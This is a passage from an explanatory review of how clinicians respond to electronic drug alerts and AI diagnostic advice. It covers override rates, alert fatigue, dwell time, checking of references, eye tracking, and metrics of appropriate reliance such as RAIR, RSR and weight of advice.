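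MedGuard's much lower override rate, about half, is also hard to compare with the 98.9%. A doctor could accept MedGuard's advice by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, but to follow an allergy alert, she usually has to give up the drug she wanted. Liu and colleagues had no comparison group, and some of them work for the company that makes MedGuard. Their results don't establish that machine learning produces better alerts than rules do.

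Override rates also depend on how hard the software makes it to continue. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* describes a system with three levels of alert. The system stopped 96.9% of the prescriptions that triggered a mandatory alert, 54.2% of those that triggered a warning, and 1% of those that triggered a reminder. Some of this difference must reflect how serious the problems were, since the hospital did not assign levels at random. Still, when doctors can barely override an alert, a low override rate is weak evidence that they agree with it.

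### Were the overrides right?

Findings from chart reviews of overrides vary at least as much as override rates do. Liu and colleagues cite a systematic review in which the share of overrides judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

Much of this variation comes from the type of alert. At a 793-bed teaching hospital where clinicians overrode 73.3% of allergy, interaction and duplicate-drug alerts, about 60% of overrides were appropriate. The share was 98% for duplicate-drug alerts but 2.2% for alerts proposing a different drug because of poor kidney function. In *Understanding physicians’ behavior*, reviewers judged 85 of 289 overrides of kidney alerts (29.4%) appropriate. The share of appropriate overrides depends on the quality of the alerts as well as on the doctors. When a Boston hospital replaced its own carefully tailored alerts with a commercial set, most overrides of kidney alerts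 in its intensive care units were appropriate. Half of the overrides the hospital reviewed were of alerts about electrolytes such as potassium, and those alerts were clinically insignificant.

Masud and colleagues cite a sixfold increase in the risk of an adverse drug event (an injury from a medicine) after inappropriate overrides. Results from the same Boston intensive care units match that figure. Two pharmacists reviewed 2,448 overrides there and judged 81.6% of them appropriate. Other reviewers, who did not know the pharmacists' verdicts, found 16.5 possible or definite adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides and 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones.

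The sixfold difference remained after adjustment for age, sex and severity of illness, but the overrides may not have caused the injuries. Of the 56 events, 52 were only possible injuries. The most common was a prolonged QT interval, a change in the heart's electrical activity that raises the risk of a dangerous rhythm but often causes no symptoms. Harm also followed some appropriate overrides, since a doctor may have good reason to choose a risky drug.

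Even a small share of inappropriate dismissals can cause a lot of harm across a country. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that clinicians in the United States dismissed 57.6 million alerts about adverse drug events in 2014. In that estimate, about 5.5 million of the dismissals, or one in ten, were inappropriate, and these led to roughly 196,600 adverse drug events.

Most appropriateness reviews are seriously limited because they examine only the alerts that clinicians overrode. In the example of 1,000 alerts, 810 of the random clinician's 900 overrides were right, so a reviewer who sampled her overrides would score her at 90%. To discover that she was not reading the alerts, the reviewer would also have to examine the 100 alerts she accepted and find that 90 were unwarranted too.

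In the Boston intensive care units, clinicians overrode only 2.3% of the alerts about unsuitable drugs for older patients, by far the lowest rate of any alert type, but 85.7% of the overrides that reviewers examined were inappropriate. These alerts may still have been successful, because if clinicians follow nearly every good alert, the few overrides that remain can be mostly mistakes. A hospital that ranked its alerts by the appropriateness of overrides would nevertheless put these last.

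### The reasons doctors give

Many systems prompt clinicians for a reason when they override an alert. The reason is logged with the override, but it is a stated measure because the clinician is reporting what she thinks or intends to do, often while trying to dismiss the alert window.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* compared doctors' stated reasons for overriding alerts with what they did next. When doctors in Boston primary care practices overrode a serious drug-interaction alert, they had to choose a reason from a list. They most often chose "will monitor as recommended" (218 of 496 overrides). For the overrides judged appropriate, an academic pharmacist then checked the charts for the relevant test within a set time, such as three days for methotrexate or two weeks for digoxin. The pharmacist found a test for 43 of the 121 promises to monitor, or 35.5%. Doctors could have ordered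 follow-up tests directly from the alert window.

Patient charts supported other reasons more often. When doctors said they would adjust the dose, they did so or monitored the patient suitably in 21 of 35 cases. When they said the patient had already tolerated the combination, the chart showed that the patient had been taking the newer drug for long enough in 63 of 78 cases. The difference may arise because a doctor who promises a test still has to remember to order it, while one who reports tolerance is describing the past.

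The chart supported the doctor's reason in only 214 of the 338 overrides that reviewers had judged appropriate. If an override counts as appropriate only when the reason was true or the doctor did what they promised, the share of appropriate overrides falls from 68% to 43%. Some patients may have had tests elsewhere that weren't in the chart. The sample also came from the 62 doctors with the highest override rates, so other doctors may be more reliable.

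The classification relied partly on what doctors said. The 338 appropriate overrides included all 78 in which the doctor said the patient had tolerated the drugs, and all 80 in which the doctor chose "other" and wrote nothing. In 70 of those 80, the pharmacist found a possible reason in the notes. The doctors may well have had good reasons for these overrides, but the log did not contain them.

Some recorded reasons mean very little. In Alabama, the most common was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 42.8%, which does not specify any precaution. Physicians there told Masud and colleagues informally that they often knew an allergy alert was coming and picked a meaningless reason, such as the default option. A tally of these reasons would reflect the layout of the menu.

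Free-text comments are more useful, because doctors who take the time to write one usually have something to report. One doctor who overrode the kidney-disease alert wrote, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". Others explained that a specialist was managing the patient's blood pressure, or that the recommended drug had previously caused a dangerous reaction. The hospital could respond to these comments by moving the alert to later in the visit, sending it to someone else or checking the allergy list, which are changes it would not have identified from the percentage of overrides.

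### Fatigue, habit or good judgment

Many researchers attribute high override rates to alert fatigue, meaning that too many alerts make clinicians less responsive to all of them. Ancker and colleagues distinguish two ways this could happen. One is overload, in which the clinician has too much information and too little time to separate the useful alerts from the rest. The other is desensitization, in which an alert loses its effect as the clinician gets used to it.

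They found some support for overload. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats. The number of patients or visits made no difference. Drug alerts were harder to analyze because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, leaving almost no room for acceptance to fall.

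Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitization. They followed six new reminders from their introduction, and acceptance peaked early and then dropped for only one, a flu vaccine reminder. Later in the season, more patients had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, though. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate*, which followed a hospital for 18 months, found larger increases in override rates among doctors who received more alerts. MedGuard's acceptance rate also fell during its first year, from 72% to 51% of prescriptions. That could be fatigue, but the hospital was adding departments over the same period, and acceptance varied from 0% in rheumatology to 97% in ophthalmology.

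Wang and colleagues tested a third explanation, that doctors dismiss alerts out of habit. They gave each doctor a habit strength, H, which starts at zero and changes after every catheter alert:

new H = old H + α × (a − old H)

Here a is 1 if the doctor dismissed the alert and 0 if not, and α sets how fast the habit forms. With α at 0.1, H rises to 0.1 after one dismissal, 0.19 after two and 0.65 after ten in a row. If the doctor then answers an alert, H drops to 0.59. An increase of one standard deviation in H raised the odds that the doctor would dismiss the next alert by 64% to 81%, depending on the value of α. Doctors of every rank behaved similarly, and most dismissals took less than three seconds (a later section considers what can be inferred from such times).

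This is good evidence that dismissal is persistent, but weaker evidence that it is thoughtless. H is a weighted average of the doctor's own past dismissals, so it can reflect a sound judgment that persists as well as a habit. A doctor who decides on Monday that a patient needs the catheter has the same reason to dismiss the alert on Tuesday. The statistical model accounted for stable differences between doctors and for how many alerts each had received about a patient, but not for whether the catheter should have been removed.

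Ancker and colleagues' data on repeated alerts can be read in the same two ways. Clinicians overrode repeats of a drug alert for the same patient 99.9% of the time if they had overridden the first one, and 58.4% of the time if they had accepted it. They may have been clicking automatically, or they may have seen no reason to change their minds about a patient whose condition had not changed.

The main alternative to fatigue as an explanation for overrides is that most are correct responses to poor alerts, and data from Alabama give this considerable support. Only 9.7% of allergy alerts there involved the exact drug on the patient's allergy list. In 70% of alerts, the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% they had received it after someone recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital could suppress between 52% and 70% of the alerts on these grounds. They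 also concede that their prescribers may override most interruptions automatically. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* warns against equating overrides with fatigue, since an override may reflect a duplicate message, a known exception or a justified decision.

Asking clinicians about alert fatigue helps only a little in interpreting override rates. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some clinicians reported less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them. These clinicians might override nearly every alert and still say in a survey that alert fatigue was not a problem.

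Better evidence comes from checking whether clinicians override more often when an alert matters less, as someone exercising judgment should. The Alabama prescribers hardly did so, overriding 98.9% of alerts when the patient had received the drug before and 98.8% when there was no record of it. They overrode 98.5% of alerts for allergies with a potentially life-threatening reaction and 98.9% of those for other allergies. Many of these alerts may still have been wrong, but it is hard to believe that prescribers were weighing each one.

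*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports a very different pattern for a more selective system, which warned clinicians about common painkillers for patients whose genes slow the breakdown of these drugs. Clinicians overrode 882 of 2,361 alerts (37%). They overrode 60% when the patient had taken such a painkiller before, but only 37 of 949 (4%) when the patient had not. They also overrode a smaller share of alerts for patients with the slowest metabolism (30%) than for those with an intermediate one (39%). Clinicians were evidently taking the patient into account, not just dismissing alerts out of habit. Some of the overrides could still have been mistakes, because previous use doesn't guarantee that the drug is safe for these patients.

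Fatigue and good judgment also lead to different predictions about what happens when a hospital removes bad alerts. If fatigue causes clinicians to miss warranted alerts, they should miss fewer once the bad ones are gone. If they were already judging each alert on its merits, their response to the warranted ones should stay the same. The overall override rate cannot distinguish between these explanations, because removing alerts that clinicians always override lowers the rate even if they respond to the remaining alerts as before. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. If the pharmacists had been overriding 930 of every 1,000 alerts and the hospital retired 500 that they always overrode, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, or 86%, without changing their response to any alert.

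A convincing test of the overload explanation would remove unwarranted alerts for a randomly chosen group of clinicians, keep the warranted alerts for everyone, and compare how often each group missed the warranted ones. The closest study that Ancker and colleagues cite is a chart review of drug-interaction alerts in which experts identified inappropriate overrides. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This supports the overload explanation, but patients who trigger many alerts at once are also likely to have complicated cases, in which any doctor would make more mistakes.

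## What decision time and checking behavior measure

Besides overrides, some systems record how long an alert stayed open and what else the clinician opened before responding. Decision time, which Tun and colleagues list among the behavioral signs of trust, is a poor guide to whether a clinician catches wrong advice. Whether the clinician opened the information that contradicts the advice is a better guide, but still an unreliable one.

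### How long an alert stays open

An alert's dwell time is the time between its appearance on the screen and the clinician's response, so a hospital can calculate it from two time stamps. *Alert dwell time* (McDaniel, Burlison and colleagues, 2015) introduced the measure using three years of drug-interaction alerts. The median dwell time for 25,965 alerts was 8 seconds, and the range was 1 to 4,913 seconds (about 82 minutes).

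An alert that stays open for 82 minutes isn't being read the whole time, and a few such values can distort an average. If nine alerts close after 3 seconds and a tenth stays open for ten minutes because someone called the doctor away, the mean is 63 seconds and the median is 3. Researchers therefore report medians, and some also discard very long times. Elias, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System*, excluded times over ten minutes. This cutoff removes long absences, such as a lunch break, but keeps shorter interruptions, such as a five-minute phone call.

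Elias and colleagues analyzed 1.2 million pop-up alerts at Duke University's hospitals and clinics. Clinicians closed 67% of inpatient alerts and 39% of outpatient alerts in under three seconds. An adult reads roughly four words a second, or about eight words in two seconds. One Duke alert, "Allergies have not been verified during this encounter", is eight words long. Another, about contrast dye for patients with poor kidney function, is twice as long. A doctor could not read the second alert in two seconds the first time it appeared, but might recognize it at a glance after seeing it fifty times.

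Elias and colleagues suspect that many of the fastest closures were automatic, as *Alert override as a habitual behavior* (2017) proposed, but they could not rule out quick recognition. Clinicians tend to spend less time on familiar alerts. When Duke introduced an alert about uncontrolled blood pressure, clinicians spent a median of 10 seconds on it in the first two months and 6 seconds from the third month on. In McDaniel and colleagues' data, the ten most frequent alerts also had shorter dwell times than alerts that appeared only once.

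Dwell time also depends on what the software requires. For inpatients at Duke, the median was 2.2 seconds when clinicians could accept the alert with a click and 7.1 seconds when they had to type a reason or choose one from a menu. Patient safety alerts stayed open for 5.2 seconds, compared with 2.6 for other kinds. Clinicians may have thought harder about them, but these alerts were also rarer and more likely to require a typed answer.

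### What a fast or slow response can mean

Researchers need to record more than decision time to know why a clinician was fast or slow. A clinician who accepts the system's diagnosis in two seconds may have already reached the same one, or may not have read it. One who takes two minutes may be checking the chart, struggling to understand the advice or talking to a nurse.

| Response | Possible explanation | What to record |
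|---|---|---|
| Fast | She had already reached the same answer | Her own answer, before the advice appears |
| Fast | She recognized the alert | Her earlier alerts, especially for the same patient |
| Fast | She did not read it | Eye movements, and whether she also accepts advice with an obvious error |
| Slow | She was checking | Which parts of the chart or which references she opened |
| Slow | The advice confused her | Repeated returns to the same text, and her own account afterwards |
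| Slow | Someone interrupted her | Gaps in mouse and keyboard activity, or work in another patient's record |

Records of decision time and checking behavior are not conclusive. A doctor who stops moving the mouse may be thinking or on the telephone. The researcher also needs a ground truth to know whether the decision was right.

A longer dwell time would still be useful if it went with better decisions. Baysari, Zheng and colleagues tested this in *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance* with 127 undergraduates who had never used a prescribing system. The students first ordered 60 drugs, with alerts on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders. They all then ordered the same 20 drugs and saw the same ten alerts, half of which flagged real errors. The correct response was to cancel the order if the alert was right and override the alert if it was wrong.

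Students who had seen few alerts in the first part spent a median of 15.6 seconds on each alert in the second part, while the other two groups spent 10.8 and 10.2 seconds. The slower group responded correctly to 86.7% of alerts, compared with 91.1% and 86.2% for the others, but these differences were not significant. Across all the students, time spent on an alert had no detectable association with a correct response, whereas the odds of a correct response were 4.5 times higher when the right answer was to override the alert.

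Baysari and colleagues suggest that students who saw many alerts learned that reading them was unnecessary. Alternatively, the first group may have been less practiced, having seen only six alerts before the second part began. The researchers also told everyone to work as quickly as possible, and students' reading times may not be representative of those of experienced doctors. Even so, the experiment directly tested whether longer dwell times go with better responses and found no sign that they do.

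### Speed as a measure of trust

A 2022 online experiment with 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine, used speed as a sign of trust. Each physician looked at eight chest X-rays and, after viewing each one, received advice from a simulated AI that was right in six cases and wrong in two. Some physicians saw a box around the part of the image that supposedly led to the AI's diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition for comparison. All the physicians could accept, modify or reject the advice, and afterwards they rated its usefulness and their confidence in their own diagnosis.

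The researchers defined "simple trust" as the degree of agreement or disagreement with the AI per second spent on its advice. In a simplified example, full agreement counts as 100 and full disagreement as −100. A physician who agrees after 10 seconds scores 10, one who agrees after 40 seconds scores 2.5, and one who disagrees after 10 seconds scores −10. Scores near zero indicate slow agreement or slow disagreement.

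| AI advice | Explanation | Correct diagnoses | Mean time on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Box | 92.8% | 19.0 s |
| Correct | Example image | 85.3% | 22.7 s |
| Wrong | Box | 23.6% | 19.6 s |
| Wrong | Example image | 26.1% | 23.5 s |

The time physicians spent on the advice varied with the type of explanation but hardly at all with whether the advice was right. Physicians whose explanations used boxes were about four seconds faster, while wrong advice slowed physicians by less than a second, not a significant difference. Simple trust was also higher with boxes, whether the AI was right or wrong. Boxes improved accuracy when the advice was correct, but when it was wrong, about three-quarters of diagnoses were wrong with either type of explanation.

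The physicians' own ratings showed nearly the opposite pattern. Neither usefulness nor confidence differed significantly between the two types of explanation. But on a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated correct advice 1.2 points more useful than wrong advice, and the other physicians rated it 0.4 points more useful. Confidence was also slightly higher after correct advice. In this experiment, then, stated measures contained some information about whether the AI was right, and response time contained almost none. (The ratings came after the final diagnosis, so they could not have warned anyone in time.)

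The researchers interpreted a high score as reliance without verification, but a high score is not enough evidence of that. Physicians looked at the X-ray before they saw the advice, and the experiment did not record what they thought at that point. A radiologist who had already spotted a collapsed lung would quickly agree with an AI that reported one, and would get the same score as a colleague who accepted the diagnosis without thinking.

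In the individual cases, the time physicians spent on wrong advice reveals little about whether they resisted it. They resisted it most often when the AI mistook a pneumonia for congestion, with 24 of 45 reaching the right diagnosis. Physicians who saw an example image spent 16 seconds on that advice, their shortest time for any wrong suggestion, while those who saw a box spent 23 seconds, their second longest.

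### Opening the reference

Checking is easier to interpret than decision time because the researcher can specify what a clinician must look at to discover a mistake. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, did this with the 120 medical students in the prescribing simulation described earlier. The built-in drug reference contained enough information to identify every planted error, and a log recorded which entries each student opened and for how long.

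In scenarios without alert software, students opened the entry for the unsafe drug 47% of the time. When the software was running but failed to flag that drug, they opened it only 15% of the time. They caught the error in 20 of the 37 scenarios where they opened the entry (54%) and in 35 of the 203 where they did not (17%). When the software wrongly flagged a safe drug, students kept the drug in 60 of the 111 scenarios where they opened its entry (54%) and in 20 of the 116 where they did not (17%).

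This is a large difference, but the log would still be a poor way to judge an individual student. Nearly half of those who opened the right entry made the mistake anyway. Lyell and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing", and suggest that people put less effort into processing what they read when software is also checking. Students caught 55 unflagged errors, 35 of them without opening the entry. In those 35 cases they presumably knew that the drug was dangerous, but a hospital that counted only opened entries as checking would have classed them as careless.

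Time spent in the reference was less informative than whether students opened the right entry. In scenarios where students opened at least one entry, those who missed the error spent 24.7% of their time in the reference, and those who caught it spent 28.4%. In a typical short scenario of 2 minutes 45 seconds, the difference is about six seconds.

Lyell and colleagues think it very likely that reduced checking caused some of the errors. However, they did not assign students to check or not, and a student who already suspects a drug is more likely to look it up. A rough calculation suggests that the drop in checking was not the main cause of the increase in missed errors. Students missed 47% of the errors without software and 77% when the software failed to flag them. If they had opened the entries as rarely without software as they did with the faulty software, and checkers and non-checkers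 had kept the same miss rates, they would have missed 54%. On this calculation, less checking explains 7 of the 30 percentage points, or 12 if the miss rates with faulty software are used instead. The rest of the increase occurred because both checkers and non-checkers missed more errors when the software was running.

Hospitals can log similar behavior in ordinary practice. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (2019) tracked 616 alerts that primary care providers opened from a list. Providers went straight to the patient's record after 34% of them. They did so more often when the alert recommended a test (47%) or a drug (55%) than when it only gave information (28%). When they did not go to the record, they kept the alert open for a median of 15 seconds. That could be enough time to decide that a routine message needed no action, but the log does not show whether they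 were right.

The same method could apply to language-model assistants that cite guidelines or journal articles. A log could record whether the clinician opened the citation, reached the relevant passage and then changed the decision. However, the drug reference was independent of the alerts, whereas an assistant chooses its own citations. A clinician who checks every citation may therefore confirm that each source exists and supports the advice, yet never see the evidence against it.

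### Eye movements

Eye tracking can show whether a clinician looked at an open page, which a log cannot. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) argues that self-reports and final decisions cannot show whether someone interpreting a chest X-ray with AI went back to the original image when the AI's output needed scrutiny.

*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 19 intensive care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses in a simulation suite. Each doctor assessed six simulated patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI's recommended doses with four explanations, and the doctor could revise the prescription. The recommendations were safe for four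 of the patients and dangerously high or low for the other two.

The doctors looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe, averaging 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) in unsafe scenarios and 704 in safe ones. Nearly all of the difference came from fixations on the recommendation. Each explanation drew about 94 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 75 when it was safe, which was not a clear difference, although the study was too small to rule one out. The explanations were identical for safe and unsafe advice about the same patient, which may have made them less useful for recognizing unsafe advice.

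Nagendran and colleagues found no strong correlation between the number of gaze fixations and how far a doctor moved toward the AI's dose, whether the advice was safe or unsafe. A doctor might look at a strange recommendation for a long time because she is about to reject it or because she is persuading herself to accept it. The doctors' ratings of how useful each explanation was also did not correlate with how much they had looked at it. With only 19 participants, the study could easily have missed moderate correlations.

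Different eye measures can also give conflicting results about what doctors attend to. Allowing for its size, the AI screen received 6.5 times as much gaze as chance would predict, compared with 1.6 times for the paper chart. But doctors blinked about 20 times a minute when looking at the screen and 6 times when looking at the chart. People usually blink less when they concentrate, so the blink rates suggest that the chart received more attention. The chart may simply have required closer reading.

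Clinicians can also check advice by asking a colleague rather than consulting a reference or a screen. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), also a simulation study, junior physicians referred their decisions to someone else more often than senior physicians did, and unsafe advice led to more referrals than safe advice. Asking a senior colleague may be the best check available to a junior doctor, but the software would record it only as a delay.

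### Which better predicts catching a mistake

On this evidence, checking predicts the detection of wrong advice better than decision time does, if the researcher records whether the clinician opened the information that exposes the error. The medical students who opened it were about three times as likely to avoid the mistake. Dwell time was not associated with correct responses in the experiment by Baysari and colleagues, and the physicians reading chest X-rays barely slowed down when the AI was wrong. However, the strongest evidence for checking comes from students in one simulation, and nobody has shown that the advantage is as large among experienced clinicians.

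Case difficulty can hide a benefit of taking more time. Hard cases take longer and produce more mistakes, so slow responses may look worse even if every clinician would do better by slowing down. Difficulty varied widely in the X-ray experiment. When the AI was correct, 160 of 165 physicians diagnosed a dislocated joint between the collarbone and breastbone, but only 87 of 161 diagnosed a rib fracture. A fair comparison of fast and slow responses must use clinicians who see the same case with the same advice.

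Experience can make both measures misleading. An expert may recognize a dangerous dose immediately and respond correctly without looking it up. In the study by McDaniel and colleagues, resident physicians spent longer on alerts than other prescribers did. The residents may have been more careful, or they may have needed more time to understand the same text.

Workload probably has the opposite effect, making checking look more protective than it is, because a clinician with too many patients has less time to check and may make more mistakes for other reasons, such as tiredness. In the prescribing simulation, students with eight drugs to prescribe spent 19.5% of their time in the reference, compared with 33.6% for those with three, but Lyell and colleagues found that neither the longer lists nor interruptions significantly changed the error rates. Real wards may be harder, since the students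 had no deadline and no other patients waiting.

A better test would record each clinician's answer before the advice appears, include some advice with known errors, and randomly require some clinicians to open the relevant reference. If opening it prevents mistakes, those clinicians should catch more of the errors. The benefit may be smaller than the students' results suggest. Lyell and colleagues note that automation bias has persisted even when researchers prompted people to verify the advice. A clinician who opens a reference only because the software requires it also has less reason to read it than one who already suspects a mistake.

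## How appropriate reliance is calculated

A clinician whose final answer matches the AI's may have followed the advice, or she may have thought the same before she saw it. To judge whether she relied on the advice appropriately, a researcher needs to know what she would have decided alone, whether the advice was right, and what she finally decided. Most researchers use a two-step design, in which the clinician answers, sees the advice and may then change her answer. Raees and Papangelis found this design in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

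Researchers have many ways of turning these facts into a score, and the scores can give opposite impressions of the same people. Küper and colleagues published enough detail about their 223 dermatologists to calculate nearly all of these scores. By one measure, the dermatologists followed most of the wrong advice they received, but by another they resisted most of it.

### The dermatologists' answers

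Each dermatologist rated 24 pictures of skin lesions on a slider from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant). After each rating, the AI's rating appeared beside the slider, and the dermatologist could revise their own. Küper and colleagues simulated the AI and made it wrong on five randomly chosen lesions. They told the dermatologists that it was about 80% accurate, but not which ratings were wrong. The AI's ratings were always 15 to 25 points from one end of the scale, so none looked uncertain.

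The scoring rule counted dermatologists' ratings near the midpoint as wrong. A rating of 61 or more was correct for a malignant lesion, and a rating of 40 or less was correct for a benign one, so a rating from 41 to 60 was always wrong. A dermatologist who rated a melanoma 55 scored the same as one who rated it 5, even though 55 leaned toward malignant. The researchers chose this rule because earlier work suggested that people who answer near the midpoint are unsure.

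If the first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, there are eight possible patterns. In *AI Shall Have No Dominion*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) use such patterns to study "technology dominance", the influence an AI system can have on human judgment. They call the harmful part of this influence automation bias and the useful part algorithm appreciation. The table shows how often each pattern occurred among the dermatologists' 5,352 decisions.

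| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Decisions | Dominance pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 543 (10.1%) | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 3 (0.1%) | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 1,245 (23.3%) | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 139 (2.6%) | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 82 (1.5%) | Detrimental over-reliance |
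| Right | Wrong | Right | 487 (9.1%) | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 (0.1%) | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 2,847 (53.2%) | Beneficial reliance |

Some of the names are confusing. For example, "beneficial over-reliance" describes a doctor who corrects her own mistake after good advice, which most researchers would call appropriate reliance.

The AI's advice led dermatologists to correct 139 wrong answers and to change 82 right answers to wrong ones. They also changed nine answers on which they had agreed with the AI, three from wrong to right and six from right to wrong. The net gain was 54 right answers, which raised accuracy from 63.9% to 64.9%. The dermatologist who improved most got four more images right, and the one who declined most got two fewer right.

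The AI alone was right on 19 of the 24 images (79%), so the dermatologists would have got 761 more answers right by copying it every time. Part of this gap comes from the scoring rule, which penalized ratings in the middle of the scale, where the AI's ratings could never fall. Counting every rating on the correct side of 50 as right could only have raised the dermatologists' accuracy.

### Agreement, switching and over-reliance

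The agreement fraction is the simplest measure:

agreement fraction = final answers that match the advice / all answers

The dermatologists' final answers matched the AI's in (543 + 139 + 82 + 2,847) / 5,352, or 67.5%, of cases, if two wrong answers count as a match. But 63.5% of their answers already matched the AI's before they saw its advice, so nearly all of the agreement was independent of the advice, which added four percentage points.

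The switch fraction leaves out the cases where the two already agreed:

switch fraction = switches to the advice / cases where the first answer differed from the advice

The dermatologists switched in 221 of 1,953 such conflicts, or 11.3%. Some researchers divide by all decisions, which would give 4.1% here, so a switch fraction is hard to interpret without its denominator.

Two groups can have similar agreement fractions but respond to advice very differently. In *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026), about 300 people recruited online predicted which university students would drop out, with help from a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Their final answers matched the AI's 73.3% of the time, close to the dermatologists' 67.5%. But those who gave a first answer switched in 34.7% of the cases where it conflicted with the AI's, about three times as often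 as the dermatologists.

Neither fraction takes account of whether the advice was right. The usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance do:

over-reliance = wrong final answers after wrong advice / all cases with wrong advice

under-reliance = wrong final answers after right advice / all cases with right advice

The dermatologists' over-reliance was (543 + 82) / 1,115, or 56.1%, and their under-reliance was (1,245 + 6) / 4,237, or 29.5%. In 543 of the 625 over-reliance cases, the dermatologist was already wrong before seeing the AI's advice, so the AI can be shown to have changed the dermatologist's mind in only the other 82.

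Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that it matters ethically whether an AI talks a doctor out of a correct diagnosis or repeats a mistake she would have made anyway. The first is worse, but the second may still do harm, since a doctor with doubts might have looked again if the AI had not confirmed her answer. A two-step experiment cannot detect this harm. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, when the first answer and the advice agree, nobody can tell whether the person relied on the advice or on her own judgment.

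### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues therefore drop every case in which the first answer matched the advice. They divide the conflicts according to who was right and calculate a score for each group:

RAIR = switches from a wrong answer to right advice / cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

RSR = right answers kept despite wrong advice / cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

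Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) are both 100% for someone who switches exactly when she should. The dermatologists' RAIR was 10.0% (139/1,384), and their RSR was 85.6% (487/569).

RSR and RAIR have to be read together, because a doctor who never changes her answer has an RSR of 100% and a RAIR of zero. An RSR of 85.6% is therefore not enough to show good judgment. A doctor who switches at random in 11% of conflicts has a RAIR of 11% and an RSR of 89%, and the two scores add up to 100% at any rate of random switching. The dermatologists' scores add up to 95.6%, which is slightly worse than random.

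When the advice conflicted with their first answer, the dermatologists switched to it in 82 of 569 cases (14.4%) where it was wrong and in 10.0% of cases where it was right. The difference would be statistically significant in a simple test that treats all 1,953 conflicts as independent, but many came from the same dermatologists looking at the same images. The advice still corrected more answers than it made wrong, because right advice conflicted with the first answer more than twice as often as wrong advice did.

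The two percentages also come from different cases. RAIR covers images the dermatologist first got wrong, while RSR covers images she first got right. The five images with wrong advice seem to have been harder, since the dermatologists, unaided, were right on 51% of them, compared with 67% of the others. A doctor who is right about a hard image may be less sure of herself and easier to sway. Küper and colleagues acknowledge that picking the five at random, without regard to difficulty, could have affected their results.

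RAIR and RSR are poor measures of an individual's reliance. On average, each dermatologist had about six conflicts with the AI when it was right and fewer than three when it was wrong. A dermatologist with two conflicts when the AI was wrong can only have an RSR of 0%, 50% or 100%. To identify doctors who are too easily misled, a hospital would need many more cases in which the AI is known to be wrong.

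Raees and Papangelis found that researchers have not settled on one approach. Ten of their 22 experiments use the older definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance, ten use the approach that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023, and two use dominance. Many use more than one measure. The table shows how many experiments use each measure and its value for the dermatologists.

| Measure | Dermatologists | Experiments using it (of 22) |
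|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 64.9% | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 56.1% | 13 |
| RAIR | 10.0% | 10 |
| RSR | 85.6% | 9 |
| Agreement fraction | 67.5% | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 11.3% | 8 |
| Under-reliance | 29.5% | 8 |
| Final accuracy in conflicts | 32.1% | 5 |

Final accuracy is the most popular measure but the least informative about reliance, because it mixes the doctor's own skill with her use of the advice. Final accuracy in conflicts is more informative. The dermatologists' final answers were right in 626 of 1,953 conflicts (32%), whereas the AI was right in 1,384 (71%).

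### Weight of advice

A doctor who moves her rating from 20 to 55 has taken the advice seriously, but none of the measures so far would show it if her answer stayed on the wrong side of the cutoff. The weight of advice measures the movement itself:

weight of advice = (final rating − first rating) / (advice − first rating)

If she starts at 30, sees advice of 80 and moves to 40, the weight is 10/50, or 0.2. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, a weight of 1 means she adopted it, and a negative weight means she moved away from it. Küper and colleagues limited the weight to between −1 and 1.

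On this measure, the dermatologists relied slightly more on right advice than on wrong advice. The difference was statistically significant but tiny, about a tenth of a standard deviation, and both averages round to 0.1. Küper and colleagues conclude that the dermatologists could distinguish right from wrong advice to some extent, but the dermatologists' switches suggest the reverse.

Both results can be true because the weight of advice also counts cases where the advice agrees with the doctor's first answer. Right advice matched the first answer 67% of the time, and wrong advice matched it 49% of the time. The same change also produces a larger weight when the doctor starts closer to the advice. Moving from 70 to 75 when the AI gives 83 produces a weight of 0.38, almost twice the weight of the ten-point move above. The higher average for right advice could therefore come partly from doctors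 who already agreed with it and became a little more certain.

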